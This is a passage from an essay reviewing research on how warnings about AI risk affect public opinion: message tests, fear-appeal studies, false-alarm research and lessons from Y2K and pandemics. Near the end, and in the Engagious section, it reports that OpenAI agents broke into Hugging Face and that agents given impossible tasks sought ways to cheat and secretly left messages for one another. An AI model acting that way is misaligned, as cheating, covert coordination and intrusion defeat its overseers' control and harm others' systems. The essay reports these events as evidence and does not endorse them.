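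Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who saw the catastrophe headlines, compared with the control group.

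| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, three or four of those would, on average, pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

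The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest did not move. The effect was less certain in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose. The only result that favours the critics is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The drop was probably chance, since it did not recur in the larger third experiment, but it means the study found no consistent distraction rather than none at all.

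In every group, people also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The caution is appropriate, because participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, which is very different from months of coverage like that of September 2026. Survey respondents can also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page.

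### Funders, journalists and legislators

Gebru and *Nature*'s editors worried at least as much about institutions as about readers, and the experiments do not test what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

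The evidence on whether talk of catastrophe pushes other risks aside is patchy. The clearest example of a government focusing on catastrophe is the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said that other bodies were better placed to deal with problems such as bias. But President Biden's executive order, issued days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and California passed laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risk in 2025. Fewer than 1% of submissions to the United Nations consultation mentioned extinction, which hardly suggests that the subject was crowding out others.

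Funders of work on present harms did not obviously pull back either. In August 2023, a few months after the spring's extinction warnings, the Ford Foundation awarded $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from a previous grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to the research institute that Gebru founded, up from $1 million over three. These are two organisations and one donor, and nobody knows what they would have received without the extinction letters.

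The evidence is thinnest on whether extinction warnings distract journalists from other AI harms. Hoes and Gilardi cite research suggesting that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up extinction themes, but this does not show that such coverage led to fewer stories about biased software or exploited workers.

Narayanan once made the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. He changed his mind before Hoes and Gilardi published, partly because of what happened in Washington. He thinks campaigners against present harms and campaigners against catastrophe have each benefited from the other's efforts there, while mostly refusing to work together.

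## Which messages change minds: the experiments

Campaigners can test messages about extinction, jobs and children on members of the public before choosing which to lead with. Several groups have run such tests, mostly in the United States and Britain, but they measured different things. Some asked people which message they preferred, others asked how worried people were before and after reading one, and a few gave people a chance to act. A message can do well on one measure and badly on another, because people may find a warning gripping without believing it, or believe it and still not sign a petition.

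### Ranking messages against each other

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their case for present harms on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and the least compelling. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

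Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. They often analyse the choices with an elaborate statistical model, but a simple score shows how it works:

score = (times best − times worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message appears 200 times, and people choose it as best 70 times and as worst 30 times. Its score is (70 − 30) ÷ 200, or +0.20. Scores range from −1, for a message always chosen as worst, to +1, for one always chosen as best. If everyone picked at random, each message would be chosen as best about a quarter of the time and as worst about as often, so it would score about zero.

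Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. All three messages about children did well, so their exact wording seems to have mattered less. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

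A message with a low score may still persuade people, because the scores only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some must be negative however good the messages are. Suppose four messages would raise support for a law by 12, 10, 8 and 6 percentage points, and everyone ranks them in that order. The last message gets the worst possible score, −1, even though it would raise support. Four messages that changed support by +2, 0, −3 and −5 points, ranked in that order, would get the same scores.

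The test lacked a control group that saw no message about AI risk, so it could not show which of these cases was closer to the truth. Hoes and Gilardi did include one, and found that headlines about extinction made people slightly more concerned about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a campaign with room for only one sentence to the American public should make it about jobs or children, but they go too far when they conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme.

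Messages that promote AI show a similar pattern. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo, describes a randomised test on 2,004 British adults. Modest promises about the National Health Service, such as shorter waiting times, persuaded people more than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Fear of death can't explain why those visions were less persuasive. Perhaps people prefer claims they can picture to sweeping ones, which would also explain extinction's low rank without a theory about mortality.

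### Measuring belief before and after

A more direct way to measure persuasion is to ask people what they believe, show them an argument, and ask again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* did this with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main poll. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments and gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

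One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, yet it was third worst at raising their estimates. Only about 45 people would have read each argument, so the exact ranking means little, and the researchers call the poll "small and scrappy". But the result is a reason for caution about any test that asks people which message they find compelling, as Trippenbach and colleagues did, because people may be reporting that a passage is clear or pleasant to read.

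In an early round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people in that round, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on balance. A sample of 40 can't establish much, but the result is a reason for caution about message tests, because nearly all of them present a warning without a rebuttal, while in an election opponents would reply within hours.

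The Harvard event is more encouraging for people who want to argue about extinction at length. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees' estimates of the danger rose even though they had heard the other side. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections that colleagues had suggested. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

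The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer each time, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Participants chose between bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median rose 20 points when the middle person moved up one band. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

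The study had no comparison audience, and Soares was one of its two authors. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the true change was even smaller.

Effects look much larger when researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. AI Impacts used different texts and questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. But participants who want to be helpful can easily say that a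 text changed their minds, and asking for their views before and after they read it makes this a little harder.

### Victims, statistics and reasons for disagreeing

Writers can make a danger easier to picture by describing a person it harms. In one experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to show the size of the problem. The researchers kept the versions similar in length and tone, and measured participants' concern about AI before and after they read.

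Both versions increased concern, but the stories about a single victim increased it more. Participants also found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the overall rise, since people may report more concern after reading anything alarming. The researchers did not test whether the extra concern lasted or led to action.

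The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. It was the only story about an imagined future event; the others came from news reports. This complicates the case for starting with harms people already see. Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a weak message partly because it is abstract and remote, but the nerve agent was remote too, and a named victim made it concrete. This is much harder to do for superintelligence, because even if a writer describes one person's death, the reader still has to believe that a machine could cause it.

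Another survey asked people why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning of 2023 about extinction from AI. In an earlier poll, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In the new sample, 31% disagreed, and some of them gave more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
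| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

Of the 31% of the sample who disagreed with the statement, 23% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, which is only about 7% of the whole sample. The most common complaint was about ranking. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half.

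Some of these people might have accepted a plainer statement that AI could cause extinction, without the comparison. The survey didn't test this, because all participants saw the same wording. People are also unreliable judges of why they hold their opinions, and someone who dislikes the whole idea may give the first objection that comes to mind.

### Who gives the warning, and what they can point to

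The objection that AI is not a threat yet is the easiest for events to rebut. The research firm Engagious found this by accident in the summer of 2026, while testing scripts about AI risk on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

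The first script's argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer struck people as implausible fearmongering.

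Engagious changed several other things between rounds, so we can't conclude from this that conservatives distrust AI executives and believe incidents. The firm added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't think was true of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. To separate the effects of the executives and the incident, Engagious would have needed to assign people at random to versions with one, the other, both or neither.

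Engagious does not report the number of participants, any scores or who paid for the work. The firm calls the optimistic script it tested the "opposition script" and describes the script's arguments as weak, which suggests that it was advising supporters of regulation. The script may not have included the optimists' best arguments.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". If these findings hold more widely, campaigners can win support for some safety laws without persuading anyone that AI might kill everyone. A worldwide halt was not among the six policies, and it is hard to see why anyone would support one without that belief.

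In dial tests of five policy messages, the British report *UK Compass* also found that the strongest named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done.

Appeals to authority may work badly even when the authorities are not selling AI. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst of all eleven. This is discouraging for campaigns that rely on lists of eminent signatories. But the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. One reader of the results suggested that people moved towards the experts' number. If so, quoting a probability of extinction can reassure people who had guessed a higher one.

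None of these tests attributed the same words to different speakers. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* and showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI's builders to cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI works against "the working man", and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's lead may owe more to the mildness of his statement than to its persuasiveness, since few people would object to moral discernment.

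Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on candidates. They told each participant about one candidate, whose party and position on AI were chosen at random, and asked whether this made the participant more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained by supporting laws that would make AI companies liable for harm to children, especially among their own party's voters. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, which had campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws. People are also poor at predicting their own votes. Even so, random assignment makes the experiment better evidence than a poll asking voters what matters to them. But the result concerns child safety, and no candidate mentioned extinction.

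The political consultancy Blue Rose Research measured a different outcome, support for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) pooled experiments on more than 1,000 short videos made between January 2025 and March 2026, and ranked topics by how much they increased that support. Populist videos about AI did best. The example script says AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises guaranteed work, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

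*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that Blue Rose was measuring how well a false claim moves voters. The criticism of the figure is fair. Even with an accurate figure, the test could not show how much of the effect came from the warning, because guaranteed healthcare is popular without any mention of AI. A video that wins votes for Democrats does nothing to build support among Republicans and may well reduce it, so the test is the wrong measure for a campaigner who wants both parties to back safety laws.

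### From opinion to action

The best evidence on action comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab sought money for message experiments that would measure actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, as well as what people said they would do.

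*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial the lab ran in March 2026. The lab registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and compared their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

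This is the strongest support so far for starting warnings with present harms. Extinction came last in Britain, as it had in the United States, in a different kind of test that at least partly concerned action. But the index, which sets the top harm at 100, shows only the order and spacing of the harms, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people acted. The petition figure combines all participants, so it does not show how many signed after reading about extinction or how many would have signed after reading nothing.

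The two tests differ on which message should replace extinction. Jobs came first among Americans but scored little more than half as much as environmental harm among the British. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their six themes, so nobody knows how Americans would have responded to it. Timing may also matter. The researchers noticed that anger about child safety surged in written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok's fake intimate images peaked. Social Change Lab also works on climate campaigns and counts the Climate Emergency Fund among its donors, so the strong result for environmental harm suits its interests, although registering the plan in advance left less room for bias.

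Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, but this does not show that making people angry would get campaigners more signatures. The lab randomized what people read but not how they felt about it, and people already inclined to sign petitions about AI may have been angrier to begin with.

The essay also compares two campaigns outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes a minute and joining a march takes most of a day, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support. Actions vary widely in effort, and research on persuasion by chatbots has found ways to measure this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants could give away a bonus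 payment or raise money by working through a clicking task, either of which takes more commitment than agreeing with a statement.

Effects may also be smaller outside surveys, where nobody pays people to read to the end. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, argues that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots sway their users, partly because researchers pay people to discuss a political topic that might never come up otherwise. Velez's eight-week field experiment had little effect on political views. It tested covert persuasion by chatbots, not open warnings about AI, so it is only indirect evidence about such warnings. But most tests of AI warnings have a similar weakness, because their participants had agreed to read or listen to whatever the researchers gave them.

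### What the tests settle and what would settle the rest

The table compares the main tests by what they measured and what they compared it with.

| Test | What it measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Preference between messages | Other messages; no control group |
| AI Impacts | Belief, before and after | A dummy argument |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Belief and priority, before and after | None |
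| Stories about victims | Concern, before and after | The same risk told with statistics |
| Engagious | Reactions and policy support in focus groups | An earlier script; no control group |
| Toscano and Stone | Stated effect on voting | Candidates with other parties and positions |
| Blue Rose Research | Support for Democrats | Videos on other topics |
| Social Change Lab | Willingness to act, and a petition | Texts about other harms |

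The evidence favours opening with present harms. Extinction came last as a short appeal to the general public in two tests in two countries. However, these results do not show that extinction warnings put people off, and the studies that measured belief before and after, or against a control group, mostly found small increases in concern. So the suggestion that much of the public is "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction looks wrong, or at least much too strong.

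Most of these experiments hardly test MIRI's case for candour, so they don't refute it. MIRI thinks a full argument can convince legislators to accept drastic measures, but the experiments mostly gave short texts to ordinary adults. The Harvard event came closest to testing the full argument, though its audience had chosen to attend.

No test shows whether concern about chatbots and children grows into concern about catastrophe. Engagious led its groups from present harms to future ones but never presented the future harms alone. No good test shows whether the same warning works better from a scientist, an executive or a politician, or whether any of these effects lasts a month.

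One experiment could answer most of these questions. Researchers would randomly give people one of five texts of equal length. The first would be about lost jobs, the second about a child harmed by a chatbot and the third about extinction. The fourth would start with the child and explain how the same lack of control could lead to extinction. The fifth, for the control group, would be an ordinary article about AI that mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, like the one a group of AI experts read in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Each warning would be randomly attributed to an AI executive, an independent scientist, a Republican senator or a Democratic senator, all real people who had agreed to the wording.

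Everyone would then see two real petitions, one for safer chatbots for children and one for a limit on the most powerful AI systems. They could also donate part of their payment. Three months later, they would take a seemingly unrelated survey that included questions about AI and a similar pair of petitions.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 25% to 30%, such a trial would need about 1,250 people for each text, or 6,250 in all. If only 60% of participants returned after three months, it would have to start with about 10,400. It would need still more to test whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently to each senator.

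The second petition, on powerful systems, matters most. If people who read about the child sign the petition on chatbots but are no more likely than the control group to sign the second, present harms do not lead to wider concern by themselves. If the text that explains the connection gets more signatures on both, campaigners should explain it openly from the start. If the extinction text does best on the second petition, even while losing on the first, campaigners who want to limit the most powerful systems have been judging their message by the wrong result.

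Researchers would still need to check the answer on people who are free to scroll past. For *Tell don't ask*, researchers did this with Extinction Rebellion, showing different messages and pictures to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff and comparing how many clicked on a link to attend a local climate talk. Telling people to come drew more clicks than asking them, especially alongside pictures of climate damage. An AI campaign could run the same kind of trial with its own warnings and count how many people turned up.

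## Why sound warnings are ignored, and whether false alarms use up trust

Accurate warnings often fail. People may have nothing to compare the danger with, see nothing they can do about it, or not trust whoever is warning them. All three problems affect warnings about AI, and research on nuclear war, public health and tornadoes gives some idea of how serious each is.

### Dangers without a precedent

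People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, which psychologists call availability bias. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, describe two other habits that lead people to neglect rare disasters. People think they are safer than others, and they focus on the small chance of disaster in the near future instead of the much larger chance over many years. For example, a 2% yearly risk becomes a 33% risk over 20 years.

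In *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age* (1986), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tried to explain why people who put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three did so little about it. He pointed out that they had no direct experience to base their fears on. Even Hiroshima was a poor guide, because a modern nuclear war would be on a different scale. Breznitz thought people faced with such a threat move from one excuse to the next as each becomes hard to believe: it doesn't concern me, there is still time, I will cope when it comes, and finally, nothing I do would change anything. He thought most informed people had reached the last excuse, and that more frightening information would only make them stop listening.

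The same excuses appear in the AI debate, where people say that superintelligence is decades away or that engineers will simply switch it off. But these may be sincere judgements about the evidence, and some may be right. Breznitz admitted that it is hard to tell denial from a real lack of concern, and that his ideas were partly speculation. Campaigners who assume that every sceptic is in denial will not learn from the sceptics who have good reasons.

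### Fear and the power to act

Breznitz's last excuse, that action is pointless, is central to research on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to act against it. The best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people who receive a warning first ask how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they become afraid and ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

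People try to reduce a danger when they believe that they can do what a warning asks and that doing it would help. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is manipulative. Someone who reads that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that they should write to their representative, is more likely to doubt that a letter would do any good than to doubt that they can write one.

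*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this theory and several others by pooling 248 samples with about 27,000 participants. It measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of their scores. The overall *d* was 0.29, so the average person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. In the table, an "efficacy statement" is an assurance that the recommended action works or that the audience can do it.

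| Type of message | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Asking for a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Asking for repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

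Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one. But messages without one still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. None of the predictions they tested about messages that mention death held up, which is another reason to doubt that reminders of death put people off.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) was less encouraging. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the response, and that measured behavior. In the six that qualified, a threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Six studies are very few, but the comparison is better controlled than that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who mostly compared messages from different studies that also differed in other ways.

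Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to examine two kinds of assurance separately. Fear appeals had more effect when they explained that the recommended action works, but telling people that they were capable of doing it made no difference. If this holds for AI, campaigners should spend less time explaining how easy it is to contact a politician and more time explaining why a law or treaty would reduce the danger.

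Participants in the summer's focus groups had this kind of doubt. According to Engagious, some liberals expected companies to flout new rules or officials to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

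Fear-appeal research is only a rough guide to AI because most of it concerns health. A vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever others do, but one letter about AI achieves almost nothing unless many other people write too. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. Researchers measured the effect on the same day in about four in five samples. The results still suggest that campaigners gain little by making a frightening message more frightening, although the last row of the table is too imprecise to settle this.

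Trust in the source also matters. In a 1975 experiment, one of the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled, Fukada warned women about syphilis and recommended a test. When the source had little credibility and the message gave little assurance that the advice would help, the more frightening version did no good (*d* = −0.19). Greater assurance alone raised the effect to 0.31, a credible source alone raised it to 0.58, and both together raised it to 0.89. Each figure comes from only 76 women, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that assurance can't fully make up for a source people distrust.

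### Whether false alarms make people complacent

Listeners distrust some warners because of their motives and others because of their track record. Many people who work on disaster warnings fear that every false alarm makes the public less likely to respond to the next warning, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) gave this fear an experimental basis. He threatened people in a laboratory with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. But people in a laboratory have little except the last alarm to go on, while people outside it can look at the sky, ask a neighbour or check another source.

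Tornadoes provide a better test, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as tornado strength and the length of the warning. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings and did not observe it directly.

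For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But they did not believe false alarms were any more common than people in other counties did. They may have picked up their neighbours' habits without counting alarms, or these counties may differ in some way the researchers did not measure.

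Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because they paid more attention to warnings. But an effect would have been hard to detect there, because on average 87% of warnings in the participants' counties had been false, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning over five years had been false.

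Missed disasters change behaviour too. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people spent points on protection over ten simulated seasons. Participants who got frequent false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed disasters spent more, even when the forecast was for safety, because they no longer believed it. People who assure the public that AI is safe therefore also risk their credibility.

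The effect of a false alarm also depends on what happens afterwards. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie (2023) advises authorities to explain why an alarm was false, because people who understand the reason usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are more damaging. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, a siren that warns of a dam collapse went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming, although the town's senior centre said the alarms had left it better prepared.

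Mackie's earlier research on Australian bushfires, summarised in Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, found that people were most tired of warnings at the start of the fire season, after a winter of media reports about the season to come. AI campaigners face a similar problem, since they cannot control how often journalists run stories about AI catastrophe.

False alarms probably use up some trust, but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Trust in warnings about AI may be more fragile than trust in tornado warnings. People in Alabama have seen real tornadoes, so they know that some alarms are true, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

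### Y2K and the pandemic

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many computer programs written before the 1990s stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that this fault, known as Y2K, could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the experts had invented the problem.

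A quiet New Year's Day fits both explanations, so systems that nobody had repaired properly are better evidence. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault was real and could do serious harm. But Italy and Russia spent far less on repairs and also had few serious failures. They may have relied less on computers or benefited from other countries' repairs, but the countries that spent more probably wasted some of the money.

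People would find it even harder to recognise that an AI catastrophe had been prevented. If governments halted the development of superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, nobody could check what would have happened without the halt, and critics could say that it had cost a fortune and prevented nothing.

By contrast, governments had acted on few of the findings from pandemic warnings and exercises when Covid arrived. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. That year, a US government exercise called Crimson Contagion simulated a flu outbreak that began in China, and officials could not agree on who was in charge. A British exercise in 2016 had concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe flu pandemic.

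Perhaps the simplest explanation for this neglect is that preparing for a pandemic costs money every year, and no voter notices when a government puts it off. None of the three causes of neglect explains it very well, because pandemics had happened before, the remedies included ordinary things such as stocks of masks, and the warnings came from the governments' own advisers. False alarms may also have contributed. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many experts had feared, and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating it. The United States then failed to replace most of the masks it had handed out.

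South Korea was better prepared for Covid-19 because it had already suffered a smaller outbreak. In 2015 a disease called MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing people on a large scale weeks before the United States.

### What a few quiet years show

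People who hear a warning and then see nothing happen should lose some confidence in the warner, but often less than they think. Suppose a scientist says AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the scientist is right and that the true risk is near zero. After three years without a catastrophe, the listener should still think there is about a 42% chance that the scientist is right.

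If the scientist is right, the chance of three quiet years was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the risk is near zero, the chance was about 100%. The listener's confidence in the scientist should therefore become:

0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 1) ≈ 0.42

The listener's confidence in the scientist has fallen from 50% to 42%. Their overall estimate of the risk in the coming year has fallen from 5% to about 4.2%, which is little reason to stop worrying. Confidence in the scientist would fall below 10% only after 21 quiet years.

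Suppose the scientist had said a catastrophe was certain within three years. The same three quiet years would prove that claim false, so the listener's confidence in the warning should fall to zero. If the scientist had been 95% sure instead, it should fall to about 5%. The danger could still be real in either case, but the public would have a good reason to seek advice about it from someone else.

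Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would lose much less credibility if nothing happened for a few years. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade is only about 1% a year, so three quiet years would lower a listener's confidence in it from 50% to 49%.

But the public may not remember the percentages. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it *could* kill everyone before the decade ends, and many people will remember only the date. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a paper on volcano warnings, notes that people stop complying soonest when they treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Mackie compares a well-made warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down.

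The weakness of this defence is that if quiet years hardly count against a forecast, the forecaster can be wrong for a long time without anyone finding out. The founders of Mechanize make a similar complaint when they call the story of AI doom unfalsifiable. The problem is worse for extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm the warning. The example also assumes the same risk every year, while most people who fear superintelligence expect little risk of extinction until someone builds it. They can answer the complaint by saying what signs they expect before it is built, such as AI systems that evade their makers' controls, and by admitting it if those signs don't appear.

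Listeners can also judge a warning by things other than its outcome. Mazur, a sociologist, used decades of hindsight to examine 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from DDT to fluoride in drinking water. Mazur looked at who had raised each alarm, how biased its main supporters were and how the media covered it, and identified features that distinguished true warnings from false ones at the outset. Mazur also stresses that acting on a false warning wastes money, frightens people and leaves regulators with less credibility when they face a real danger.

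### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, people who feared loss of control over AI could point to a real event. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake, and many of those agents started looking for ways to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another.

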